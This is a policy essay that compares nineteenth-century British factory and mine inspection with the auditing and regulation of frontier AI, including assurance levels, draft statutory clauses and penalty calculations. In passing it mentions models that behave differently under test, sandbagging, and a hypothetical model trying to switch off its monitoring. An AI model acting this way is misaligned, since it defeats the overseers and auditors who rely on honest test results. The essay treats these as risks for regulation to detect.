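If an AI model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the inspector can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about one in a thousand. No Victorian inspector could be so exact about a mine. However, if customers make a million similar requests a day, that rate still allows up to 1,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Laboratory tests of Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because the cars' software detected the tests and fully controlled emissions only while they ran.

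A computer can record every request, answer and change of settings, so an AI developer's logs can be far fuller than a mill register, though the developer could still falsify them. Monitoring software can also check a model remotely every hour, whereas a mines inspector might not return to a pit for years. The software covers only the systems it is connected to, so inspectors still need to visit to look for others.

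### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor's report should therefore state how much assurance it can support. Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to standardise this. Each level adds to the access auditors have at the level below.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the audit can miss | Rough cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
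| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Achievable in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; compute records; interviews across departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
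| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine anything; extensive continuous monitoring | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; checks on the chips themselves; several independent audit teams; unannounced visits | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

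At AAL-1 the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements, much as Tremenheere did. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and looks for "sandbagging", where a model performs below its real ability. The conclusions rest mainly on evidence the auditor gathered, but they assume that the sample is typical and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. An inspector under the 1850 Act who went down a pit and walked part of the workings was in a similar position.

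Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They call AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. Both levels depend on tools that were not ready when they wrote the paper. AAL-3 requires an account of all the company's compute, with cryptographic proof of which training run produced which model, and a thorough study of the models' internal workings. AAL-4 also requires checks that nobody has altered the chips or the monitoring software, including taking sample chips apart. Their estimated dates for both levels assume that serious investment begins soon, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

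The other obstacle is organisational. The top levels need accredited teams that stay for years. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit, and an oversight body must be able to inspect it. AAL-4 would probably also need government involvement and staff with security clearances.

Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have some interest in a larger market for audits. Their caution about the top two levels is more believable because it limits what auditors can sell today.

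The scale mixes technical advances with powers that a legislature could grant now, such as letting a regulator visit unannounced or interview whomever it likes. Unannounced visits appear only at AAL-4, but factory inspectors could make them in 1833. Authority to examine any part of the business appears at AAL-3, and the 1844 Act gave inspectors access to every part of a factory. The EU has moved up the scale unevenly, since its officials can demand the weights of a general-purpose model but have no right to visit the people who trained it.

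### Adding tests to the specimen clause

Four more subsections would cover the testing of models:

> (16) An inspector may test any version of a model, with or without its safeguards. The inspector may also test a product as customers receive it, through ordinary accounts and without telling the developer.

> (17) Every finding must state the version, settings and date it covers. The developer must notify the regulator of any later change of a kind the regulator has listed. The finding is then suspended until an inspector has reviewed the change.

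> (18) The developer must keep a working copy of every version it releases or uses internally, with the settings and software needed to run it, for five years after it last uses that version.

> (19) It is an offence to design or train a model or product to behave differently in order to mislead a test. A developer that finds evidence that a model behaves differently under test, whatever the cause, must report it to the regulator within seven days.

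Subsection (17) could overwhelm a regulator with notices, because developers adjust their products constantly. The list of changes that require notice should be short and limited to those that matter, such as a new tool or a weaker filter. Subsection (18) creates a security risk, because every stored version is one more thing to steal. A regulator could reduce that risk by letting developers keep old versions offline.

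American and European law already banned devices like Volkswagen's when the company installed them, but the ban did not reveal the cheating. The second half of subsection (19) is there because a developer may discover a problem in a model that it did not intend. If the only rule were a criminal offence, the developer's lawyers might advise its researchers not to look for such problems.

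## Prosecuting and fining offenders

In the Rochdale district of Lancashire, people called the usual fine under the 1833 Factory Act the "sovereign remedy", after the gold coin worth £1. Magistrates could reduce penalties and readily did. *A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) concludes that a mill owner often did better by overworking children and paying the fine than by obeying the law.

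### From complaint to penalty

Suppose a ten-year-old worked twelve hours in a cotton mill, three more than the law allowed. Under the *Factories Act 1833*, someone first had to complain on oath and give the owner written notice. The summons could name the firm instead of each partner, and delivering it to a manager was enough.

One magistrate or one inspector then heard the case. An inspector could convict an owner solely on what he had seen himself. The Act's form for seizing a convicted owner's goods allowed for this by offering a choice between "upon the Oath of a credible Witness" and "upon my own View". The owner could appeal only if the charge was forgery.

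The inspector or magistrate could set a fine below the £1 minimum, or let the owner off, if the offence was neither wilful nor grossly negligent. A parent who lived on their child's wages could also be fined £1. If the owner did not pay and his goods did not cover the debt, he could be jailed for up to two months.

Under section 30, if a servant or workman had broken the law without the owner's knowledge, the court had to convict that person "in lieu of such Master". In cotton mills, the spinner usually chose and paid his own child assistants. According to Hutchins and Harrison, a Commons committee heard in the late 1830s that masters tried to shift the penalty onto him. An AI developer could similarly blame a contractor or a junior engineer for a test that nobody ran. A statute should let a court punish the individual only in addition to the company.

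The Act also treated a repeated offence as a single one until the accused had received written notice. An owner who had overworked fifty children for a month before his first notice might owe one fine for all of it, and the magistrate could set that fine at £1, less than five old pence a child.

### Why inspectors stopped trying cases

Parliament took away the inspectors' power to try cases in 1844. Hutchins and Harrison say the power had become "an embarrassment" to them in their proper work. An inspector depended on owners and workers to talk to him, and they had reason to be careful with a man who might later sentence them on his own evidence.

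The 1844 Act also required two magistrates to hear each case, neither of whom could be a factory occupier or the father, son or brother of one. It gave complainants two months to act instead of fourteen days, and it raised fines.

These changes left the inspectors dependent on local magistrates. Those in the east and south of England generally supported them, but around Manchester, according to Hutchins and Harrison, employers often sat on the bench and dismissed Leonard Horner's complaints without giving a reason. The new rule should have kept mill owners off these cases, but it did not exclude an owner's cousin or business partner, or employers in other trades. After one case failed three times, Horner reported that every factory in that magistrates' division could now break the factory rule at issue and he could do nothing about it.

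An AI regulator should also have to let someone else decide its cases. A legislature can help it avoid the difficulty Horner faced by sending all those cases to one court whose judges hold no shares in the AI industry.

### Six cases from 1862

The National Archives' *Reports of Inspectors of Factories* reproduces a page from an 1863 report that lists six prosecutions, five in South Wales and Monmouthshire and one in Lancashire.

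| Defendant | Offence | Workers involved | Fine | Costs | Charges withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Jones, near Bridgend | Work after 6 p.m. | 3 | £1 | £1 | 2 |
| John Jones, near Newbridge | Work after 6 p.m. | 4 | £1 | £1 10s. 3d. | 3 |
| William Llewellyn, near Neath | Work after 6 p.m. | 5 | £2 | £3 9s. | 4 |
| John Howell, near Blackwood | Work after 2 p.m. on a Saturday | 4 | £1 | £2 15s. | 3 |
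| Samuel Harris, near Abergavenny | Work after 2 p.m. on a Saturday | 4 | None | £1 14s. | All |
| William Kirk, Burnley | No surgeon's certificates | 2 | £3 | £1 | 1 |

The six owners paid £8 in fines and £11 8s. 3d. in costs, or about 18 shillings for each worker, so penalties were still small despite the increases of 1844. In most of these cases the inspector charged the owner separately for each worker, won one conviction and dropped the other charges if the owner paid the costs. This saved time in court but lost the advantage of a fine for each worker. Kirk had one charge dropped "in consideration of the state of trade", while the American Civil War was cutting off Lancashire's cotton.

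Six cases are too few to represent the whole country, but complaints about low fines persisted. In 1905, the Home Secretary told the Commons that he agreed with his inspectors that some magistrates' penalties appeared inadequate (Hansard, 1905).

### Did the prosecutions succeed?

Historians have disagreed since the 1980s over whether the courts applied the Factory Acts impartially. A. E. Peacock's *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts, 1833–55* (1984) started the exchange by defending the record of the prosecutions. Bartrip's *Success or failure?* (1985) questioned that verdict, while Nardinelli's *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts* (1985) proposed an explanation for the success. Peacock's reply, *Factory Act Prosecutions* (1985), raised the possibility of "a hidden consensus" between the two sides.

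The conviction rate in the six cases is much higher when counted by owner than by charge. Five of the six owners (83 per cent) were convicted. But the inspectors brought 22 charges, one for each worker, and only five (23 per cent) led to a conviction.

Conviction rates also rise when inspectors give up on hostile courts. An inspector who brings 100 cases before friendly magistrates and wins 90, then brings another 100 before hostile ones and wins 20, has a conviction rate of 55 per cent. If he stops going to the hostile courts, his rate rises to 90 per cent, but he no longer enforces the law in half his district. Horner came close to doing this after his three dismissals.

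In *The Conventionalization of Early Factory Crime* (1979), the sociologist W. G. Carson argued instead that so many respectable manufacturers broke the Acts that officials could not treat them all as criminals, and that everyone came to see the offences as a normal part of business. The nickname in Rochdale and the charges dropped in return for costs both fit his account.

Other evidence suggests that breaking the law was not the norm. Horner told a Commons committee in 1840 that the twelve-hour limit for young persons was probably effective in nine-tenths of mills. Manufacturers who obeyed the law petitioned Parliament for protection from competitors who did not, which they would hardly have done if they had thought the offence normal. Horner had an interest in saying that his work succeeded, but he also told the committee how hard it was to check children's hours. Probably, most owners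 kept roughly to the limits and the courts did little to stop those who did not.

An AI regulator could prevent a similar dispute by publishing every breach it finds, including those it decides not to pursue. Outsiders cannot judge the number of convictions without knowing how many offences the inspectors chose not to prosecute.

### How the relay system worked

The Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited women and young persons to ten hours' work a day from May 1848, but the law still let a mill employ them at any time between 5.30 a.m. and 8.30 p.m. Owners could therefore run a mill for longer than ten hours by staggering these workers' hours in relays. Few wanted to while trade was poor, but relays spread quickly when it recovered in 1849. The factory inspector Leonard Horner counted 114 mills using them in his district. Most ran from 6 a.m. to 7.30 p.m. with ninety minutes for meals, which left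 the owner twelve hours of production.

A mill could do this on paper with six groups of workers, each taking a different two hours off. In this example, everyone stops for breakfast from 8 to 8.30 and for dinner from 12.30 to 1.30.

| Group | 6–8 | 8.30–10.30 | 10.30–12.30 | 1.30–3.30 | 3.30–5.30 | 5.30–7.30 | Hours worked | First start to last finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off | Work | Work | Work | Work | Work | 10 | 11 hours |
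| B | Work | Off | Work | Work | Work | Work | 10 | 13½ hours |
| C | Work | Work | Off | Work | Work | Work | 10 | 13½ hours |
| D | Work | Work | Work | Off | Work | Work | 10 | 13½ hours |
| E | Work | Work | Work | Work | Off | Work | 10 | 13½ hours |
| F | Work | Work | Work | Work | Work | Off | 10 | 11½ hours |

Adult men, whose hours the law did not limit, worked all six periods.

Suppose the manager makes group C work through its break. An inspector who arrives at 11 a.m. finds these women at their machines, and the manager tells him that they belong to group D and will have their break at 1.30. To prove otherwise, the inspector has to watch one of the women all day or persuade her to give evidence against her employer. Counting the women at work would not help much, because the groups need not be the same size.

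Real timetables were more confusing than this one. An inspector named Howell described "shuffling the hands about in endless variety", so that a full set of workers was never in the room together. The manager of one of Manchester's largest mills told Horner that with relays, even "if there were twenty inspectors we could defy them all". In a March 1850 debate recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons*, Lord Ashley cited a mill owner with more than 1,000 workers who said he could cheat an inspector even if the inspector lived in the mill.

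Relays were hard on workers even when the owner kept to ten hours. Ashley read out a letter about a mill at Stalybridge that sent 335 women and young persons out for half an hour or an hour at different times of day, whatever the weather. Some lived two miles away, so they could do little except wander the streets.

### Ryder v Mills

The inspectors believed relays were already illegal. Under section 26 of the 1844 Act, everyone's hours counted from when the first child or young person began work in the morning. In the timetable above that is 6 a.m., so ten hours of work and the meal breaks would be over by 5.30 p.m. for all six groups. The owners answered that the section fixed when the counting started but did not require the hours to be continuous.

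The government's Law Officers agreed with the inspectors, but many magistrates agreed with the owners, and employers sent the Home Secretary many petitions. In August 1848 he advised inspectors not to prosecute a mill for using relays unless they had reason to think that someone had worked too long, which relays made hard to detect. The English inspectors replied that he had no power to suspend the law, and went on prosecuting. James Stuart, the inspector for Scotland, thought his colleagues too attached to the letter of the Act. Employers complained that the law differed between Yorkshire and Lancashire, and could even differ from one parish to the next.

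Horner took a test case, *Ryder v Mills*, to the Court of Exchequer, one of the higher courts, and the inspectors lost early in 1850. Baron Parke said the court strongly suspected that Parliament had meant to ban relays. But it could punish an owner only if the Act contained "words indicating plainly and clearly" that Parliament had done so, and it found none.

There was ample evidence of what Parliament had intended, but it could not make up for a phrase missing from the Act. Ashley told the Commons that the Home Secretary responsible for the 1844 Act had confirmed the inspectors' reading in writing a year later. Horner said he knew at first hand what the drafters had meant. Drafters of AI laws often leave a difficult term for guidance or a regulator to settle later. That may work for a duty to cooperate, but it is risky for an offence, because a court may give the developer the benefit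 of any doubt.

### A rule that a clock could check

Ashley asked the Commons for a short bill to restore what Parliament had meant. A conference of lawyers concluded that no single clause could do this. The government instead proposed a fixed working day, which became law in the 1850 Factory Act. Women and young persons could work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., or between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals. On Saturdays they had to stop at 2 p.m.

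An inspector could now prove an offence by finding a worker at her machine at a quarter past six, instead of having to reconstruct her whole day as he did under the old rule. Five of the six cases from 1862 were of this kind.

The fixed day that gave this certainty also lengthened the working week by two hours, to 60, with ten and a half hours of work allowed on weekdays. Delegates of the Short Time Committees, which had campaigned for the ten-hour day, debated the offer at the Cotton Tree Tavern in Manchester on 12 May 1850. They resolved to ask for ten hours within the fixed day, but not to endanger the bill if they failed. Some of the more radical reformers called Ashley a traitor for accepting the offer. The delegates had the better judgement, since a limit that inspectors could enforce was worth more to them than a slightly shorter one that nobody could.

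The Act's fixed hours did not cover children under thirteen. Ashley tried to include them and lost, the second time by a single vote. His opponents suspected that he really wanted to shorten the day for men, who could not run the machines without help. Inspectors soon found 257 mills where 3,742 children stayed on to assist the men after the women and young persons had gone home. Parliament extended the fixed day to children in 1853.

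### Tremenheere's prosecutions

The *Mines and Collieries Act 1842* set a tougher penalty than the factory law. An owner had to pay between £5 and £10 for every person he employed illegally, so larger offences brought larger fines, and magistrates could not reduce the penalty to £1.

Tremenheere hired lawyers or agents, whom he called "professional gentlemen", to collect evidence for the magistrates. His best-known success was at the Rhymney Company's collieries in South Wales, where he secured the dismissal of thirty women. At the statutory rates, the company could have been fined between £150 and £300 for employing them.

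In his report for 1847, which described these results, Tremenheere admitted that the convictions he secured had not had "any very permanent effect". Maddison adds that he sometimes declined to prosecute at all, apparently because he thought it a waste of public money. The mines earned such high returns that owners went back to the same practices once a case was over.

In *Notes on the Mining Districts*, a manager who kept boys under ten underground, despite two earlier prosecutions in his district, said that the others were doing the same. His reasoning made commercial sense, because if he alone had obeyed the law, his costs would have risen while his competitors' stayed the same. Prosecuting one pit in a district did not change that calculation for the rest.

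### When a fine deters

Suppose an owner saves an amount G each year by employing one person illegally, faces a fine of F, and has a chance p of having to pay it in any year. If he cares only about money, the fine deters him when:

p × F > G, or p > G ÷ F

The table gives the chance of a fine at which he would break even.

| Saving per worker per year | With a £5 fine | With a £10 fine |
|---|---|---|
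| 10s. | 10% | 5% |
| £1 | 20% | 10% |
| £2 10s. | 50% | 25% |
| £5 | 100% | 50% |
| £10 | The fine cannot deter | 100% |

An owner who saved threepence a day on wages by hiring a nine-year-old boy gained £3 2s. 6d. over 250 working days. A £10 fine would deter him only if he expected to pay it about one year in three.

Tremenheere could not have come near that. At the later inspectors' pace of about 139 visits a year, one man would have reached 6 per cent of Britain's 2,400 or so collieries annually. Even if every visit had led to a conviction and the maximum fine, the penalty would have deterred only an owner who saved less than about 11s. 7d. a year by breaking the law, or roughly a halfpenny a day. Deterring the owner who saved threepence a day would have required a fine of £54. Tips from miners may have helped him find offenders, but an inspector who stayed above ground must have missed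 many.

The calculation leaves out legal costs, embarrassment and any wish to obey the law for its own sake. These probably explain much of the compliance that did occur.

### The American penalty caps

California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 had caps ten times as high.

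Fortune reported in November 2026, in "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter", that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, the company earns $1 million in under eight minutes and $3 million in about 23 minutes.

In his case against shorter hours, the economist Nassau Senior used the example of a mill that produced goods worth £115,000 a year, which Hutchins and Harrison quote. A £1 fine was 1/115,000 of that amount. The largest fine California can impose for one violation of SB 53 is 1/68,000 of Anthropic's annualized revenue. As a share of sales, that is less than twice the £1 fine and about a twelfth of the £20 maximum of 1833.

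The same deterrence calculation applies to AI as to mines. Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size could release a model a week earlier by skipping a safety test promised in its published framework, and the new model would raise its revenue by 5 per cent. The early release would bring in about $65 million in extra revenue. If the developer had an even chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $129 million to remove the incentive. The gain in profit would be smaller because serving customers is expensive, but a $1 million penalty could deter the developer only if that gain were less than one per cent of the extra revenue.

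A cap of 1 per cent of annual revenue would be about $680 million in this example. With an even chance of detection, a fine of that size would outweigh the revenue from releasing up to five weeks early. The European Union's cap of 3 per cent would outweigh the revenue from an even earlier release.

A flat cap on fines also burdens smaller companies more. SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, and a company just above that line needs more than 17 hours to earn $1 million. As a share of revenue, a $1 million fine is about 136 times as large for that company as for Anthropic, although Anthropic's models may well be more dangerous.

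The total fine depends on what counts as one violation. The 1833 Act counted one offence a day however many children were involved, while the 1842 Act counted every worker. If a developer uses an untested model for ninety days, a court might find one violation or ninety, and the fines could differ by $89 million. A legislature should define a violation in the statute, since *Ryder v Mills* suggests that a court may read an unclear penalty narrowly.

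A developer publicly found to have misled a regulator could lose customers, staff and government contracts, on top of any penalty. That threat is strongest for a company that markets itself on safety, so regulators still need fines that deter the others.

### Which AI duties can be proved

A large fine deters nobody if the state cannot prove the breach. The main duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act vary a good deal in how easy it is to prove a breach.

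| Duty | What the state has to prove | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (SB 53) | That the framework was missing from the developer's website | Easy |
| Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified model (SB 53) | The two dates, and that the model was new or the change substantial | Easy for a new model, arguable for an update |
| Report a serious incident within 15 days (SB 53) or 72 hours (RAISE Act) | That the event met the definition, and when the developer knew of it | Hard without internal records |
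| Follow its own framework (SB 53) | What the framework promised, and what staff did | Depends on how precise the framework is |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk (SB 53) | That the statement was false or misleading, and that the good-faith exception does not apply | Hard |

The first duty is as easy to check as the 6 p.m. rule. The 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is harder to check because its start date is unclear. Suppose an engineer notices on 1 March that a model has tried to switch off its monitoring. The security team confirms it on the 20th, and the lawyers decide on the 28th that it meets the legal definition. A report on 10 April is 25 days late if the deadline runs from 1 March, but two days early if it runs from the 28th. The developer controls the evidence for all three dates, as a mill manager controlled the list of who was in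 group C.

A better rule would apply from an event that leaves its own record, such as a member of staff raising a suspected incident. The rule could require the developer to log every suspected incident on the day it is raised, and to send the regulator the log every week, even if it is empty. An inspector who later found an engineer's message raising an incident on 1 March, and no log entry for that day, could prove a breach without having to establish when the company as a whole "knew".

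The word "substantially" could allow an evasion similar to the relay system. A developer could release a much stronger model as a series of small updates and argue that none of them was substantial. The regulator could prevent this by setting a limit on total changes since the last report, measured by added training compute or by scores on listed tests.

Precise rules have drawbacks. The 1850 Act banned relays even in mills that had used them honestly, and it would have stopped a woman who preferred to start at nine and finish at eight. A fixed waiting period before each release would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, and might hold up an urgent security fix unless the law made an exception. A date proves only that a report arrived on time, so inspectors would still have to read it. These rules are most useful for cheap, frequent enforcement, which leaves investigators more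 time for cases where they have to prove what people knew.

Four subsections of the specimen clause could cover these points:

> (20) A developer may not release a model until 14 days after giving the regulator the results of every test on the regulator's published list. The regulator may shorten this period in writing. An update that only repairs a security fault is exempt if the developer notifies the regulator on the day of release.

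> (21) A developer must log each suspected safety incident on the day anyone working for it first reports the matter internally, and must send the log to the regulator every week, including weeks with no entries.

> (22) The maximum fine for a breach is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or three times what it gained from the breach, whichever is higher. Each model and each day counts as a separate breach, but the total fine for one course of conduct may not exceed 10 per cent of turnover. A court may punish an individual as well as the developer, but not instead of the developer.

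> (23) The regulator brings cases before a court and may not decide them itself. Each year it must publish how many breaches it found, how many it pursued or dropped, and how many cases it won. If a minister asks it to drop a case, it must publish the request.

The multiple in subsection (22) follows from the deterrence calculation. A fine of three times the gain deters a developer that thinks it has more than a one-in-three chance of being caught. Deterring a company that thinks its chance is lower would take a higher multiple or more inspectors. The last sentence of subsection (23) would not stop a minister from sending a circular like the one of August 1848, but the public would know about it.

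## Acting on danger, and whether the mines became safer

Under the 1850 mines Act, an inspector who found a dangerous pit had to point out the danger to the manager. If the manager did not fix it within a reasonable time, the inspector could report the case to the Home Secretary. The inspector could do nothing more, and the men could keep working in the pit in the meantime.

The Home Office also restricted what inspectors could say. In its letter of instructions, quoted in Boyd's *Coal Mines Inspection*, it told them it was "no part of your duty to enforce any particular mode of ventilation". According to Maddison, they could give advice only if an owner or agent asked for it. Without such a request, an inspector could therefore tell a manager that the air was bad but not how to improve it.

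The government had chosen these limits deliberately. In July 1849 the MP Thomas Duncombe introduced a bill, based on a miners' petition, under which inspectors would have visited every colliery at least four times a year and ordered any alterations they thought necessary for safety. The Home Secretary opposed it because he did not want government to take over any of the responsibility that "justly attached to the owners". A year later Forster, the MP who thought his own colliery needed no inspector, raised the same objection to the government's much milder bill. According to Hansard, he doubted that inspection would help small collieries, since it would move part of the responsibility from the owner to the inspector. He also warned miners not to let trust in the new law make them less careful.

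### Darley Main and Washington

In January 1849 an explosion killed 75 people at Darley Main Colliery in South Yorkshire. The inquest jury returned a verdict of accidental death but asked the coroner to tell the government that it should appoint "a scientific and practical person" to inspect collieries. According to the official reports on the explosion, which Maddison quotes, the jury believed an inspector would have "strongly pointed out" the faults in the ventilation. The jurors assumed that the owner would then have corrected those faults. The 1850 Act created roughly the kind of inspector they had asked for.

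The next test came in August 1851, when an explosion killed 35 people at Washington Colliery in County Durham. Boyd calls the colliery "Workington" in his main text but "Washington" in the list of explosions at the back of his book. So this was the pit that some miners had refused to enter, though they did not tell Dunn why. Poor ventilation had caused fatal explosions there as recently as 1849.

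The Washington jury thought Dunn could have prevented the explosion if he had been able to inspect the pit and enforce his recommendations. Dunn agreed in the inspectors' printed report for 1851, and complained that owners were reluctant to ask for his opinion. But the 1850 Act already let him enter any colliery without an invitation. The jury's verdict implies that he had not examined this one. If so, a power to stop work would not have helped him, because he had not seen the danger.

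Inspectors sometimes persuaded an owner to close a pit. Joseph Dickinson, the inspector for Lancashire, found Bent Grange Colliery near Oldham so dangerous that he dared suggest only that work stop until the owner had arranged proper ventilation. According to Boyd, the colliery did have to stop, but his list of explosions records 16 deaths there in October 1850 and another 20 in July 1853. An inspector who persuaded an owner to stop work had no say over when it resumed.

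### The 1852 proposal to stop work

Between November 1850 and June 1851 the inspectors recorded 524 deaths in collieries outside Wales, and they predicted 1,150 for the whole country in 1851. Members of Parliament were alarmed, and the following year a Commons committee proposed letting inspectors stop work at any colliery that was evidently in great danger if the owner refused to make it safe. George Stephenson had suggested much the same to the 1835 committee.

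The 1852 committee damaged its case by endorsing the steam jet, which the inspectors' experiments soon discredited. Nicholas Wood, a leading mining engineer, called some of the committee's suggestions "startling", and the proposal for a power to stop work made no progress.

The committee wanted inspectors to be able to close a mine "until the right measures were taken", but it was wrong about the steam jet. Inspectors who shared its opinion could have closed pits that used furnaces until the owners installed steam jets, which were worse. Because an inspector can correctly judge that a pit is dangerous and still choose the wrong remedy, a safer rule lets him stop the work but leaves the owner to choose the remedy, which the inspector then checks.

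A conference of coal owners in 1854 objected that giving inspectors greater powers would require one or more courts of appeal. The miners' delegates, who wanted inspectors to have much more power, also asked for a board to judge between inspectors and managers. Both sides thus agreed that stronger powers would need a means of appeal, but the owners used this as an argument against granting those powers.

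The best case for giving inspectors the power to stop work came from South Wales, where an inspector found a danger in time but could not make the mine's owners act on it. In 1852 Herbert Mackworth warned the owners of Cymmer Colliery about its ventilation. He later made further suggestions and drew up safety rules for them. They ignored him, and in July 1856 an explosion killed 114 people. The manager had seldom gone underground and had left the pit to a barely literate overman, or foreman. An inquest jury found the manager, the overman and the firemen (the officials who checked for gas) guilty of manslaughter, but a higher court acquitted them on technical grounds.

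### The rules of 1855

By the time of the Cymmer explosion, the 1855 Act had given inspectors seven general rules to enforce at every colliery. One covered ventilation and another covered steam boilers. The other five covered shafts, requiring fences, linings, signals between top and bottom, and a brake and position indicator on the winding engine.

Each colliery's owner also had to write special rules suited to its conditions and get the Home Secretary's approval. Maddison says the bill originally had inspectors approve the rules, but MPs gave that job to the Home Secretary. Some owners tried to use the rules for other purposes. Dickinson found drafts that would have punished miners for missing church on Sunday or for arriving on Monday "dirty, or with an old beard".

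An owner who broke the rules could be fined up to £5, plus up to £1 for every day the breach continued after an inspector's written notice. Ignoring a notice for a year could cost £370, whereas the 1850 Act had imposed no fine for it. A miner who broke a special rule faced a £2 fine or up to three months in jail. Boyd calls the later Act "a master's measure", since its rules came mainly from a conference of 49 owners' representatives, six inspectors and four miners' delegates.

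Written rules did not guarantee safe practice. Lundhill Colliery in Yorkshire had a complete code of rules, safety lamps and plenty of air when an explosion killed 189 people in February 1857. But the managers had not directed the air to the coal face, they let miners choose whether to use the lamps, and nobody enforced the code. An AI inspector who checked only whether a developer had a safety framework could approve a company that didn't follow its own.

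### Burradon

In 1858 miners at Burradon Colliery in Northumberland repeatedly complained to the manager about the ventilation. He did nothing, so they wrote anonymously to Dunn, who examined the pit and recommended several improvements. The managers carried out only some of them. On 2 March 1860 an explosion killed 76 people, and Dunn blamed inadequate ventilation.

Maddison, relying on the inspectors' printed reports for 1860, treats Burradon as proof that inspectors needed power to enforce their advice. A remark by Dunn, quoted by Boyd, complicates this. Dunn said that the colliery had been in "a fair and satisfactory state" in 1858, but that the managers had since pressed for large quantities of coal from a limited area and extended the workings a long way uphill. Firedamp tends to collect in the higher parts of a mine because it is lighter than air.

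If Dunn really thought the pit satisfactory in 1858, he would not have closed it then, even with the power to do so. He needed to know that the managers had since changed it. After 76 people died, Dunn had a reason to say that the pit had been sound when he inspected it. But his explanation is plausible, because managers could greatly alter a mine in two years, and his 1858 assessment did not cover workings they had not yet dug.

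Burradon also gives some support to Forster's fear about responsibility. A manager whose pit an inspector has just found satisfactory can easily answer his men's next complaint by citing that finding. The specimen clause already suspends a finding about an AI model when the developer changes the model in certain ways. It should also state that an inspector's approval is no defence if the developer later causes harm.

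### How the death rate changed

About a thousand people died in British coal mines in each year of the 1850s, and slightly more died each year in the early 1870s, but the workforce had grown a great deal by then. The rates below come from the figures in Dickinson's table of deaths and employment, which Boyd reprints.

| Cause | Deaths per 1,000 workers a year, 1851–60 | 1861–70 | 1871–72 | Change from 1851–60 to 1871–72 |
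|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.54 | −46% |
| Falls of roof and sides | 1.53 | 1.30 | 1.13 | −26% |
| Shaft accidents | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.35 | −59% |
| Other accidents underground | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.50 | +3% |
| Accidents on the surface | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 | −7% |
| All causes | 4.07 | 3.33 | 2.71 | −34% |

At the first rate, a miner who worked for thirty years had about a one-in-nine chance of dying in an accident, compared with about one in thirteen at the last rate.

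Boyd's own comparison runs to 1875 and shows a larger fall, to 2.3 deaths per thousand, but the figures after 1872 also cover ironstone, fireclay and shale mines, and later Ireland. Recorded employment rose by 94,000 between 1872 and 1873 while deaths rose by nine, so part of the apparent improvement probably came from adding mines to the count. Boyd also overstates the fall in explosion deaths for 1871–75. His figure of one death for every 2,864 workers is the average of five yearly ratios. Dividing total employment by total explosion deaths gives one for every 2,432.

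Inspectors' returns were incomplete in the early years, and Boyd gives both 1,062 and 984 deaths for 1851. If inspectors missed more deaths at first than later, the true improvement was larger than the table shows, so better reporting cannot explain the fall. The employment figures are a more serious weakness, because Dickinson's original return was only approximate. If he undercounted miners in the 1850s, the early death rate was lower than it looks.

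Nobody kept a national count before 1850, so the earlier trend is also unknown. The rate may already have been falling, or it may have been rising, since mines were getting deeper and gassier. If it was rising, the inspectors achieved more than the table suggests.

### Inspection or better equipment

Sir Frederick Abel, a chemist who had served on a royal commission on mine accidents, thought that much of the improvement since 1850 was "unquestionably" due to the inspectors and the rules of 1855. But in *Mining Accidents and Their Prevention* (1889), he credits the fall in shaft deaths to guided cages, better winding engines and ropes, and greater care by officials and workmen. He also describes dangers created by new equipment. Powerful engines now pulled trains of coal wagons underground at up to ten miles an hour, which helps to explain why the rate of "other" accidents did not fall.

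Critics and supporters of the inspectors agreed that mining had become safer. Alexander Macdonald, the MP who accused inspectors of dancing with the rich, told Parliament in 1878 that the workforce had at least doubled since about 1850, while annual deaths had risen only from just over 1,000 to just over 1,200. He still thought miners benefited much less from the law than they should.

In 1855 Dunn reported fewer deaths in his district. He had more reason than most to claim credit for inspection, but he attributed the fall to a "universal feeling of improvement" in the industry. The new mining school in London and the engineers' institute in Newcastle had both opened since the 1850 Act. The inspectors may have encouraged that feeling, but Dunn thought it would have spread without them.

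The historian P. W. J. Bartrip was also doubtful, and in a 1983 article that Maddison quotes, he found it "hard to maintain" that the 1850 Act took state intervention much further. His argument is about how much the state did, so it does not show that inspection had no effect on safety. Still, six inspectors who rarely reached a pit and could not give orders are unlikely to have caused a large national improvement.

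The changes in deaths by cause suggest that the rules of 1855 did more to reduce deaths than the inspectors' visits. Deaths fell most in shafts, which five of the seven general rules covered, and next most in explosions, which the ventilation rule was meant to prevent. Deaths from roof falls, which none of the rules addressed, fell less. We would expect this pattern if the rules worked, but engineers were also improving shafts faster than other parts of the mines. The two explanations overlap because Parliament was requiring brakes and indicators that the better collieries already had.

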